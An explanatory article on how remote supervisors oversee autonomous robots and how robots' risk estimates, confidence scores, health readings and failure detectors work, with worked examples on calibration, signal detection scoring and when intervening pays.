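# Showing a Robot's Risk Estimate to a Remote Supervisor: What Helps People Decide Quickly and Well

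## What does a remote supervisor do, and what is a risk estimate?

A remote supervisor is a person who watches a robot from a distance, answers its requests and can step in when it gets into trouble. The robot does most of the work by itself. Underground search robots, sidewalk delivery robots and driverless cars all operate in roughly this way. Some such robots can also produce a risk estimate, which is an estimate of how likely they are to fail at what they are about to attempt. A supervisor who sees this estimate in time can help before the robot fails. Whether the supervisor gives the right help depends on what they can see and still change at that moment.

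A ground robot in a tunnel might slow down beside a heap of debris. Its supervisor has a map that the robot draws as it goes, a delayed video feed, and a second task to do. The supervisor can wait while the robot looks for a way round, send it a waypoint (a spot on the map to head for), take manual control and drive, or abort and call the robot back. While deciding, the supervisor makes no progress on the second task.

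In September 2021 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its Subterranean Challenge. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects in an unfamiliar underground course, and only one person per team could direct the robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the run of Team MARBLE, which came third with four robots. Its supervisor had a map with a movable goal marker, a game controller for driving, and compressed pictures from the two walking robots at one frame a second. The supervisor took over a robot five times, for 217 seconds on average, or 18 of the 60 minutes in total. Two of those takeovers, one through a narrow cave corridor and one through fog, led to eight of the 18 objects the team found. Two others only kept robots from leaving the course. The fifth, an attempt to walk a robot down some stairs, failed because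 the radio link kept dropping.

### Supervisory control and the three remote jobs

Researchers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the term a strict and a broad meaning. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments while a computer closes the control loop, sensing the results of its own actions and correcting them. The broad sense also covers cases where the computer only turns the person's commands into detailed actions, or raw data into a summary, without reacting to the results by itself.

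Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening where necessary, and learning for the next plan. A risk estimate matters most when the supervisor is deciding whether to intervene. Ideally, they say, a system should give its supervisor all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form. It should also alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and suggest actions or at least lay out the likely results of the alternatives. Four decades later, most experiments with risk displays in effect test one or another of these recommendations.

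Writers on road vehicles have done the most to divide the supervisor's work into separate jobs. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control methods at road works, describes remote monitoring as a one-way flow of information from the vehicle to the person. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes two ways of organising remote monitoring, in which operators either watch camera feeds continuously or turn to a robot only when an alert comes in.

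*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) bases its definitions of the other two jobs on SAE J3016, the engineering standard for driving automation. Under that standard, remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still does the driving. Remote driving, or direct remote control, means the person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time.

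In the tunnel, waiting is monitoring, sending a waypoint is assistance, and picking up the controller is direct control. Aborting is harder to classify. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft rule, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lets a remote assistant tell a vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes every immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Under its definition, even a person who only watches the road, ready to make such an intervention, is a remote driver. International rules have not settled the matter either. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a draft UN regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination.

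These borders affect what a robot must report and when. A person who watches so they can brake needs the warning while the robot is still moving, but someone answering a question from a robot that has already stopped can take longer. All of these acts, from a one-word answer to ten minutes of driving, are interventions in the plain sense that they change what the robot does.

Between advice and driving there is a whole range of methods, and Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, sort them by how much of the vehicle's own software still has to work:

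- In direct control the person steers from the video, and performance depends heavily on the delay and stability of the network.
- In shared control the person still steers, but the vehicle can override a command that would cause a collision.
- In trajectory guidance the person specifies a path and its speeds, and the vehicle follows them.
- In waypoint guidance the person marks points, and the vehicle plans its own motion through them and may deviate around obstacles.
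- In interactive path planning the software proposes several paths and the person picks one.
- In perception modification the person outlines something that the vehicle has wrongly taken for an obstacle and marks the area as free.

(*Introducing ROADS* files trajectory guidance under assistance, whereas Majstorović and colleagues file it under driving, so a reader who compares studies should look at what the person actually did.)

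The best method for handling the debris depends on what has gone wrong. If the robot has mistaken a patch of dust for an obstacle, correcting its perception is enough. If the gap is real but tight, setting a waypoint on the far side may not help, because the robot's planner must still find a path through the gap. Team MARBLE had set its planner to use cautious values for the robots' width and height, which kept them out of tight spaces. Its supervisor drove through the narrow corridor manually.

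Experienced supervisors seem to spend little time driving robots by hand. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 12 half-hour search missions with two experts, who had each completed about 100 earlier runs. When the experts could step in, they drove by hand for about two minutes per mission. They spent 70% of the time using "directed autonomy", in which the robots divide tasks among themselves and the person assigns a task or marks a region as a priority. These teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots explored without direction.

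When the experts could steer the robots, though, they reviewed each detection an average of 103 seconds after the robot made it, compared with 68 seconds when they could not steer. Steering probably took attention away from reviewing. But each expert ran the hands-on mission first and the hands-off mission second on the same course, so familiarity may explain some of the gap.

### What distance takes away

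Someone beside the robot would hear its foot slip on loose stone and could lean over to look behind a heap of it. The remote supervisor has only the interface, which Seo, Young and Irani (2020), in *How are your robot friends doing?*, call the only gateway between operator and robot. Majstorović and colleagues name delay and reduced awareness as the two main problems with direct control. At one frame a second, a robot walking at one metre a second can be a metre ahead of its position in the latest picture, and the link's delay adds to that distance.

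Because bandwidth is limited, a supervisor also has to choose which data to request. *CERBERUS* (2022), an account of another team in the same competition, describes a supervisor who saw throttled, compressed images and could request specific sensor data to judge a situation better. Each request takes time that the supervisor may not have.

The map can also be incomplete or wrong. Team MARBLE's laser scanners covered only 16.5 degrees above and below the horizontal, so its robots did not plan routes down stairs they approached from above. When one of the legged robots fell, its position tracking failed, and the map showed a long, winding corridor that did not exist. On the screen, a false corridor like this can look much like a real one.

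### Risk, confidence and health

Risk combines the probability of a bad outcome with how bad that outcome would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a probability *p* of losing *L* gives an expected loss of *p* × *L*. When several things can go wrong, the total expected loss is the sum of these products.

Suppose that climbing over the debris carries a 10% chance of a fall that puts the robot out of action for the rest of the mission, and that going round takes three extra minutes for certain. With 50 minutes left, the climb has an expected loss of five minutes, and the detour is better. With 20 minutes left the expected loss is two minutes, and the climb is better. The chance of falling has not changed at all. Team MARBLE's robot fell just before the 40-minute mark and cost the team about 20 minutes of its work; the same fall in the fifth minute would have cost 55. (The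 sum counts only lost time. A team that has to pay for the robot, or a rescue service with someone trapped behind the debris, would put other numbers in.)

A risk estimate is the robot's own assessment of the probability that it will fail and, where the robot gives it, of the resulting loss. A confidence report expresses the same estimate as a chance of success, such as "90% sure of getting across" instead of "10% chance of failing". Confidence reports usually leave out the loss, so a robot that might scrape a leg and one that might fall down a shaft can both report 90% confidence. Confidence can also refer to being right rather than succeeding. A robot may be 90% sure that the object in a picture is a backpack, but that figure doesn't indicate whether the robot can reach it.

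A health reading describes the robot's present condition. Seo and colleagues, who tested displays for robot teams in a series of pilot studies, reduced it to connection, battery, physical damage and waiting messages, each with three levels. Such readings can feed into a risk estimate but cannot replace one, because a robot with a full battery, a strong connection and no damage may still be at the edge of a drop.

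Risk estimates are calibrated if events happen as often as the estimates predict. For example, about one in ten climbs given a 10% chance of failure should fail. Robots compute their estimates in several ways, and the results are not always calibrated.

### Situation awareness

To use any of this, the supervisor needs what researchers call situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the tunnel, perceiving means noticing that the robot has slowed beside a heap. Understanding means working out that it slowed because its planner can't find a wide enough gap, not because the video has frozen. Foreseeing means expecting the robot to turn back within a minute if nobody helps.

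A person can fail at any level. Team MARBLE's supervisor received information about three further objects but missed them under the workload, which was a failure to perceive. Mistaking the phantom corridor for a real one would be a failure to understand.

Health readings mostly support perception. A risk estimate is a forecast, so it directly supports the third level, projection, and can skip the second, comprehension. A supervisor who reads "30% chance of failure" with no reason attached knows that the robot may fail, but not whether setting a waypoint, taking over or having the robot retreat would lower the risk.

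*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) discusses the automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as the automation becomes more reliable. Zhou and colleagues list four things that predict shifts of attention between parts of a screen: how conspicuous a part is, how much the person expects to happen there, how valuable looking would be, and how much effort it takes. Expectation may be part of the explanation for the conundrum, because a supervisor has little reason to expect a problem from a robot that almost never fails.

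### Scoring a supervisor's decisions

Experiments need a way to say whether a display made people decide better, and the share of correct decisions turns out to be a poor one. Suppose that a robot proposes an action 100 times and that 80 of the proposals are right. One supervisor responds like this:

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
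| Advice is wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of right advice that the supervisor accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the supervisor rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, which happened 12 times. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice, which happened 8 times.

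In all, the supervisor decided correctly 80 times out of 100. Somebody who accepted every proposal without looking would also have scored 80.

Signal detection theory provides two further measures, one of how well a person tells right advice from wrong and one of how readily the person agrees. Both use the function *z*, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. *H* is the hit rate, and *F* is the share of wrong advice the person accepts, here 60%.

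- Sensitivity is d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). Here it is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of zero.
- Bias is c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Here it is −0.77. A negative value means a lean towards agreeing, and a positive one a lean towards refusing.

A warier supervisor accepts 56 of the 80 right proposals and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Both rates are 70%, sensitivity is 1.05 and bias is zero. This supervisor tells good advice from bad about as well as the first one did but is less inclined to accept it. Over-reliance falls from 12 cases to 6, under-reliance rises from 8 to 24, and the total score drops from 80 to 70. The warier supervisor is still the better one if accepting a bad proposal does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a good one, as it surely does when there is a shaft behind the debris.

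So a display that only makes people more suspicious changes their bias, and it may look like a success or a failure depending on how often the robot was wrong. A display that helps people see which advice is wrong raises their sensitivity. It also helps to check what an experiment counts as a hit, because studies of alarms often use the word for a failure that the person noticed.

None of these measures includes time. During Team MARBLE's run, the robots' detectors sent 21 reports of visible objects, of which ten were false and five repeated earlier finds. The supervisor judged all 21 correctly, passing on the six good new ones and ignoring the rest, but three other objects went unnoticed in the same hour.

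## How does a robot estimate its own risk, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

A robot about to cross a heap of debris can estimate its risk in three broad ways. It can simulate the crossing many times and check how the attempts end. It can start crossing and check whether its progress matches its predictions or its sensors show signs of trouble. If it learned its skills from examples, software can compare the activity inside its control network with records of earlier successes and failures. Each method produces a number, but these numbers measure different things, and most are not probabilities of failure.

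### Simulating the task first

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) present a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. The robot rates five things: how well it understood the task, how well its model of the world matches reality, how good its planning software is, how likely its plan is to produce acceptable outcomes, and how it has done on similar tasks before. The rating of outcomes, called outcome assessment, comes closest to a risk estimate.

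To estimate its own risk, the robot needs a world model, which is a simulator or a trained network that predicts what will follow each action. The robot runs its plan through the model many times. The runs end differently because the model includes chance events, and the robot compares their outcomes with the worst outcome the user would accept.

Suppose four waypoints lie beyond the debris and the supervisor needs the robot to reach at least three. In the simulated runs, the robot reaches 4, 3, 2 or 0 waypoints. Software calculates a margin for each outcome *z* using the threshold *t*, which is 3 here. The margin is *z* − *t* + 1 if the outcome is acceptable and *t* − *z* if it is not. The software then multiplies each margin by the outcome's probability.

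| Waypoints reached | Probability | Margin | Probability × margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 2 above | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 above | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 below | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 3 below | 0.6 |

The acceptable outcomes add up to an "upper moment" of 0.9 and the unacceptable ones to a "lower moment" of 0.8, so the ratio is 1.125. The lower moment is an expected loss, counted in waypoints instead of minutes. Waypoints come in whole numbers, so without the extra 1 above the threshold, reaching exactly three, which is acceptable, would add nothing to the score.

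The ratio can take any value from zero to infinity, so the last step squeezes it into a fixed range with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number *x* into 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Israelsen and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio first. The result then simplifies to the upper moment divided by the sum of the two moments, here 0.9/1.7, or 0.53. (They also stretch the scale to run from −1 to 1, on which the same robot scores 0.06.)

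Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, print the formula without the logarithm, which gives 0.755. The difference matters because their scheme labels 0.53 "fair" confidence and 0.755 "very good". The printed formula also cannot give a score below 0.5, because the ratio is never negative, so a robot using it would report at least fair confidence even when it was certain to fail. Their own robot reported "very bad" confidence, which requires a score under 0.25, so the logarithm is probably missing only from the printed formula and not from the software.

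The chance of success in this example is 0.6, which would count as "good" under the same scheme. The score is lower, at 0.53, because it also depends on how far each outcome lies from the threshold. Another robot that reaches exactly three waypoints 77% of the time, and none otherwise, would also score 0.53, even though a supervisor who only needs three waypoints should prefer it to the first robot.

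When only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Omega ratio, which divides the chance of an acceptable outcome by the chance of an unacceptable one. Here the chance of success is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the sigmoid of its logarithm is the same 0.6.

The number of simulated runs also matters. Israelsen and colleagues used 1,000 or 10,000 in their delivery truck examples, while Conlon and colleagues used ten. If a plan's true failure rate is one in ten, a set of ten runs will contain no failures about 35% of the time. The lower moment is then zero and the score is 1, which means complete confidence.

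A robot can plan well and still get a low score. The simulated truck had to reach its destination without being caught by a motorcycle gang. It followed the best possible plan for its road network, but the gang caught it slightly more often than it got through, so its score was negative. In a case like this, the supervisor should consider changing the task, because no better plan exists.

### Keeping the estimate fresh

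A score computed before the robot starts is out of date as soon as something changes, such as a new rockfall. Conlon and colleagues therefore use event-triggered assessment, which reruns the simulation only when the robot observes something surprising. Rerunning it continuously would also keep the score current, but one full reassessment took 46 seconds on average on the desktop computer they used.

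They measure surprise with the surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. It runs from 0, for an observation that was extremely unlikely under the model, to 1, for the most likely observation. Suppose the world model predicts that after ten seconds the robot will be 5 metres into the tunnel, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the robot is at 4 metres, the index is 0.32, because nearly a third of the predicted positions are at least 1 metre off in either direction. At 3 metres, the index is just under 0.05.

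The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Before setting off, the robot simulates its plan, stores the predicted positions for each moment and reports a first score.
2. On the way, it compares each observation with the stored prediction, which takes about 0.003 seconds. If it monitors several quantities, the most surprising one counts.
3. While the index stays above a chosen threshold, the last report stands.
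4. When the index falls below the threshold, the robot reruns the simulation from its current position, includes any obstacles it has discovered, and reports a new score.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, first tried this on a simulated robot that chose among three delivery points on a grid with craters and dust. The robot made 100 attempts in each condition, with a surprise threshold of 0.05. Event-triggered assessment did no better than a single assessment at the start when the obstacles stayed put, but it led to significantly more deliveries when they moved after ten steps. In a separate test, the robot's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, which would help a supervisor who has taken over decide when to hand back control.

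The 2024 tests used a real wheeled robot on a course of about 4 metres, with 20 runs per condition. The surprise index averaged 0.91 when the world model included the sandbags on the course, 0.60 when the model left them out, and 0.26 when a cardboard box unexpectedly blocked the way. Conlon and colleagues then ran ten demonstrations with the first author as supervisor. In each one, the robot stopped at a box, reran its simulation and reported very bad confidence. The supervisor drove it round the box, the robot reported very good confidence, and it finished the course by itself. The demonstrations show that the parts work together, but not how other people would use the system, because the supervisor had designed it.

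With the threshold at 0, the robot reports once, before it starts, and at 1 it reruns the simulation constantly. Conlon and colleagues found that higher thresholds brought the reported scores closer to the "ground truth" but took more computing time. Their ground truth was the same simulation, rerun at every step, so the comparison measures how up to date the scores were. It doesn't test whether the robot succeeded as often as the scores predicted.

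Even a triggered report can arrive late. The robot in the demonstrations stood still behind its box during the assessment, but one that kept walking at one metre a second would travel 46 metres before an assessment of that length finished. The trigger can also be slow. In one set of simulations, Conlon and colleagues set a 1-metre minimum for the predicted spread of positions to guard against an overconfident model. With that spread and a threshold of 0.05, a robot could be almost two metres out of place before a reassessment began.

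### Adding up the signs of trouble

A robot without a usable world model can watch for signs that something is wrong. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou borrowed this idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into one score. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) describes their five vitals for a wheeled robot, which are progress towards the goal, speed, vertical jolts, growing disagreement between two estimates of the robot's position, and noise in its laser scanner.

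The software uses a curve to convert each vital into a "probability of suffering". For speed, the probability is about 0.10 after the robot has been almost stationary or moving too fast for one second, and 0.90 after four. For disagreement about position, the probability rises by 0.2 for each second that the disagreement keeps changing, up to a maximum of 1. The software combines the five probabilities with equal weight into a single figure, *P*, and calculates health as the sum of *P* × log *P* over a period of time.

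"Probability" is too strong a word for these values. Ramesh and colleagues shaped the curves from preliminary trials and their experience with several robots, and they checked the final score against the time a robot took to finish, not how often it failed. The formula is also odd as printed. *P* × log *P* is zero when *P* is either 0 or 1, and lowest when *P* is about 0.37, so a robot with every vital at its worst would be rated as healthy as a robot with no problems.

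In the tests, though, health fell as runs got slower. The rank correlation between average health and completion time was −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on a real robot, where −1 would mean that a slower run always had lower health. Part of this correlation is built in, because speed and progress towards the goal, which feed into health, are themselves close to measures of slowness. On the real robot, health dropped below −1.4 when the robot got stuck or could not find a path, so the system could call a supervisor at that threshold, but the robot would already be in trouble. Health also dipped in the easiest condition, when the robot only slowed down to plan a way round some obstacles.

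Conlon and colleagues object that this kind of health score describes the robot's current state but doesn't show whether a problem will affect the outcome. A robot slowed to half speed by mud may still arrive with time to spare. In *Robot Health Indicator*, Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023) rescaled health to run from 0 to 1 on the supervisor's screen and coloured it green above 0.7. A supervisor could misread 0.7 on that scale as a 70% chance of success.

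### Detectors for robots that learn by imitation

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers train these models mostly on demonstrations. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for such robots, they succeed at 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on and 30–60% of new ones.

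Some of these networks already give a probability to each movement they choose, but that probability can be a poor guide to whether the robot will succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) explains that imitation teaches a network which movement a demonstrator would make next, not whether the attempt will work, so a robot can keep giving its movements high probabilities after missing its grasp. In *SAFE*'s simulated tests on new tasks, four scores built from these probabilities did little better than guessing. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the failed run got the worse score 54–62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

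The detector in *SAFE* is instead a much smaller network that takes in the large network's internal activity and produces a failure score at each moment. It learns from whole runs labeled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. Its best version ranked 78% of pairs correctly on new tasks in simulation, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

Someone has to decide how high a risk score must be before the supervisor is alerted. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the detector scores how far recent behaviour departs from normal and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs. Many recent detectors set that threshold by conformal prediction. The engineer records how the score changes during a batch of successful runs, then sets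 a time-varying threshold that all but a chosen share of such runs, say 10%, should stay under from start to finish. If new runs take place in the same conditions as the reference runs, at most 10% of the successful ones will set off a false alarm.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not the share of failures the detector will catch. An alarm at the 10% setting does not mean that failure is 90% likely.

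A detector by Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, shows how large the gap can be. They wanted a method that needs no examples of failure, since staging failures can damage the robot or its surroundings. Theirs looks for two signs:

- Unfamiliar observations. One network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on scenes from successful runs. On unfamiliar scenes the copy is poor, and the size of the error measures the novelty.
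- Uncertain actions. The robot's control network generates a batch of possible next movements for the same scene. If they scatter instead of falling into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the network has no clear plan.

The robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so the detector raises an alarm only if both signs persist over a short period. Across five tasks, the version with the best balance of accuracy and speed caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed, but it also flagged 35% of successes. If a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, such a detector will flag 91 of the failures and 315 of the successes, so only 22% of its alarms will come before a failure. Raising the alarm on either sign alone caught at least 93% of failures but flagged more than half of the successes.

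Römer and colleagues set the permitted share of false alarms between 1% and 10%. The version that flagged 35% of successes used a type of threshold that the guarantee does not cover, but the two types it covers still flagged 13% and 16%. This is probably because the guarantee holds only for familiar conditions, and the tests included blocks of new sizes and ropes in new positions. The team also used the same successful runs to train the detector and to set its threshold, which strictly speaking invalidates the proof, although they report that it worked well in practice.

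### When 10% means 10%

All of these methods can put a figure such as 0.9 on a supervisor's screen, but its meaning depends on the method.

| Figure on the screen | What 0.9 means |
|---|---|
| Outcome score, from 0 to 1 | The expected surplus over the threshold is nine times the expected shortfall |
| Surprise index | The latest observation is close to the prediction |
| Health bar | The robot shows few signs of trouble at the moment |
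| Learned failure score | The robot's internal activity resembles that of runs that failed |
| Calibrated chance of success | Nine out of ten attempts like this one succeed |

Only the last of these can be used directly to calculate expected loss. Someone choosing between climbing over the debris and taking a three-minute detour needs to know how often such climbs fail.

Calibration is also different from the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, as *CalVLA* points out. A robot that fails one climb in ten and reports a 10% risk before every climb is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the supervisor decide which climb to stop. Another robot might report a 2% risk before every climb that fails and 1% before every climb that succeeds. Its reports separate failures from successes perfectly, but a supervisor who took the percentages at face value would never step in.

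Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to study calibration in these robots, and found that the robots' confidence did not match how often they succeeded. They propose two corrections that take little computation. The first rewords the instruction several ways and averages the robot's confidence over the versions. The second, Platt scaling, fits a sigmoid to past results so that a raw score of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.7 if only 70% of such attempts succeeded. They fit the sigmoid separately for different parts of a movement. *VLAConf* (2026) first scores how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations, then uses recorded outcomes to turn that score into a probability.

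Checking calibration takes many attempts. If a robot makes 50 climbs with a stated 10% risk, about five should fail, but even if the estimate is correct, chance will put the count anywhere from two to eight about 90% of the time. A claim of 1% risk is harder to check, because it takes about 300 attempts in a row without failure to be 95% sure that the true risk is no higher than 1%. A delivery robot may make that many trips in one neighbourhood, but the evidence for a search robot's figures has to come from simulation or from other places, because it will not go through one collapsed tunnel 300 times.

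### Conditions that the estimate does not cover

Evidence that a risk estimate works in one setting may not carry over to another. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the detector from *SAFE* on a real robot arm that faced new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector scored 0.41 with one of the two control networks they tried. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed.

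Their remedy is to add distracting objects and reword the instructions beforehand, let the robot try again, and include these runs when they train the detector and set its threshold. Depending on where they used the extra runs, the score rose to between 0.45 and 0.58, still below the score for calling everything a failure. With the other control network, using the extra runs for both training and setting the threshold raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, above the 0.77 for calling everything a failure. These scores are averages over nine threshold settings, so a team that picked its setting well might do better. The method helps most with changes that somebody anticipated.

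Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulated robot can only fail in ways that its world model includes. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) acknowledge that their work on outcome scores assumes the model describes the task perfectly and the robot fully understands what the user wants. Their ideal is something like a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking position that also estimates its own likely error. Engineers trust that error estimate because they have checked it against real sensor data, and an outcome score needs the same kind of check.

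Conlon and colleagues point out, for example, that a concrete block and a cardboard box can look the same size to a laser scanner, although a robot can drive over one more easily than the other. Team MARBLE's fallen robot produced a map with a corridor that did not exist. A simulation based on that map could have sent the robot down the corridor and given the plan a good score.

Event-triggered assessment catches some of these errors because it compares the model's predictions with what happens. But when the two differ, it runs a new simulation with the same model. If a robot slows down on sandbags that it cannot recognise, the new simulation will leave them out and predict a normal drive from there on. Conlon and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated test of the full procedure by giving the robot a sensor that could recognise the rough ground.

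Their interface showed the supervisor how well the robot's predictions matched its observations, next to the outcome score. The two together are more informative than the score alone. If the observations keep differing from the predictions after a rerun, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the supervisor should give little weight to the new score, even if it is high.

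## What information lets a supervisor act?

Information is actionable when it can change which action is best. Even an accurate risk estimate may not do this. If a supervisor would take over the robot at the debris heap at either 30% or 35% risk, a display that distinguishes the two doesn't help them decide.

### When stepping in pays

Whether to step in depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the robot fails if nobody helps.
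- *L* is the cost of that failure.
- *e* is the share of such failures that help would avert.
- *c* is the cost of intervening, including the other work that the supervisor neglects meanwhile.

A supervisor who leaves the robot alone faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. One who steps in pays *c* for certain and still faces the failures that help cannot avert, for a total of *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*). Stepping in is better when this total is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to:

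*p* × *L* × *e* > *c*

Suppose a fall deducts 100 points from the score, helping deducts 8, and help prevents 80% of falls. The supervisor should then help when the risk of a fall is above 8/(100 × 0.8), or 10%. Before the 8-point deduction, helping saves an average of 4 points at 5% risk and 12 points at 15%. A display that distinguishes 5% from 15% therefore changes the decision, but distinguishing 30% from 35% does not, because the supervisor should help at either level.

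The same calculation gives the benefit of a display. If half of all climbs carry a 5% risk and half carry 15%, a supervisor who can't tell them apart loses an average of 10 points per climb, whether they always help or never do. With a display that shows which is which, the supervisor helps only with the riskier climbs and loses an average of 8 points. If the risks are 30% and 35%, the average loss is 14.5 points with or without the display.

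Errors in the estimate also matter only when they change the supervisor's choice. Reporting 35% when the true risk is 30% does no harm here, but reporting 8% when the true risk is 12% leads the supervisor to the wrong choice.

Most supervisors have more than one way to help, and each has its own *e* and *c*. Sending a waypoint might avert half of the failures and cost 2 points, while driving by hand might avert 80% and cost 8. It is then best to leave the robot alone below 4% risk, send a waypoint between 4% and 20%, and drive above 20%. The supervisor no longer needs to tell 5% from 15%, since a waypoint is the best choice at both, but does need to tell 15% from 25%. How precise a risk display needs to be therefore depends on what the supervisor can do.

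### How time changes the rule

To help, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, choose an action and carry it out before the failure, so *e* shrinks as the time left decreases. In the table, help averts 80% of falls if the supervisor finishes in time. The chances of finishing in time are invented for illustration.

| Time left | Chance of finishing in time | *e* | Risk above which help pays |
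|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 0.80 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 15 seconds | 20% | 0.16 | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 10% | 0.08 | 100% |

With ten seconds left, this kind of help is not worth starting even if the robot is certain to fall. Unfortunately, the risk is often clearest at just this point. A robot with one foot over the edge can be very sure that it is in trouble, when a more doubtful warning a minute earlier would have been more use. Quick actions keep their value for longer, so a stop button may still be worth pressing when it is too late to plan a route. (When the robot should interrupt its supervisor is a further question, because every early warning also has a cost.)

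### Six things to show

Each quantity in the rule points to something that the supervisor needs to know.

| Information | What it affects | Example at the debris heap |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong, and where | *e* for each action | The planner finds no gap wide enough on the left side |
| Time left | *e* | The robot reaches the edge in 40 seconds |
| Consequence | *L* | A fall would end the robot's mission |
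| Available actions | *e* and *c* | The supervisor can send a waypoint, but the link is too slow for driving |
| What the robot will do by default | *p* | If nobody helps, it backs out and tries the right side |
| Age of the data | All of them | The picture is eight seconds old |

The cause can change the decision even when the risk stays the same. In the earlier example, at 15% risk, the waypoint gains 5.5 points on average and driving gains 4. If the supervisor learns that the problem is a narrow gap, and that waypoints prevent only a tenth of such failures, the waypoint loses half a point on average and driving becomes the better choice.

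Much of the evidence on these items comes from people who work with robots. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people for an hour and a half each. The interviewees had used their robots for about three years on average, and 14 of them worked in robotics research or engineering. The robots included search robots, mine-inspection drones and apple pickers. Some interviewees worked beside the robot instead of supervising it remotely.

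All 16 participants agreed that the awareness they need varies during a mission, rising in difficult terrain, for example, and falling when a robot is doing well by itself. Eight complained of busy or duplicated displays. Senaratne and colleagues conclude that a supervisor does not need to know everything at all times, which makes sense because most details cannot change the supervisor's decision during a safe stretch.

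Eleven of the interviewees described acting late because they were slow to see that the robot needed help, and nine described missing the need altogether. Eleven had taken a wrong action because they misread the situation, and five had stepped in unnecessarily. Experienced operators are therefore familiar with these problems, but the counts don't measure how often they happen. The interviewers had explained the theory of situation awareness and then asked for examples of failures in situation awareness, so some reports were to be expected.

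### What is wrong, and where

Several of the search-robot operators told Senaratne and colleagues about a robot that was moving slowly on a rocky slope. Its operator took over and forced it uphill, and it rolled over and broke the drone on its back. The operator could see that the robot was struggling but couldn't judge the ground from the screen. A high risk figure would probably have made things worse by giving the operator another reason to take over. In another case, an operator kept trying to help a robot through a narrow doorway without realising that it had caught on the frame.

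Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested whether naming the problem helps. They analysed results from 14 university staff and students who supervised a wheeled robot in a simulated disaster area. In each of two five-minute trials, participants looked for victims, got the robot to an endpoint and compared pairs of 3-D shapes as a second task. They could let the robot follow its planned route or drive it themselves.

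In one trial the screen also showed three scores from 0 to 1, for radiation, noise in the laser scanner, and signs of people such as dropped belongings. With the scores, participants switched control mode faster when the situation changed, and they reported less workload and more confidence in their understanding of the scene. They did not find significantly more victims or reach the endpoint significantly more often. But each trial had only two victims, which left little room for improvement.

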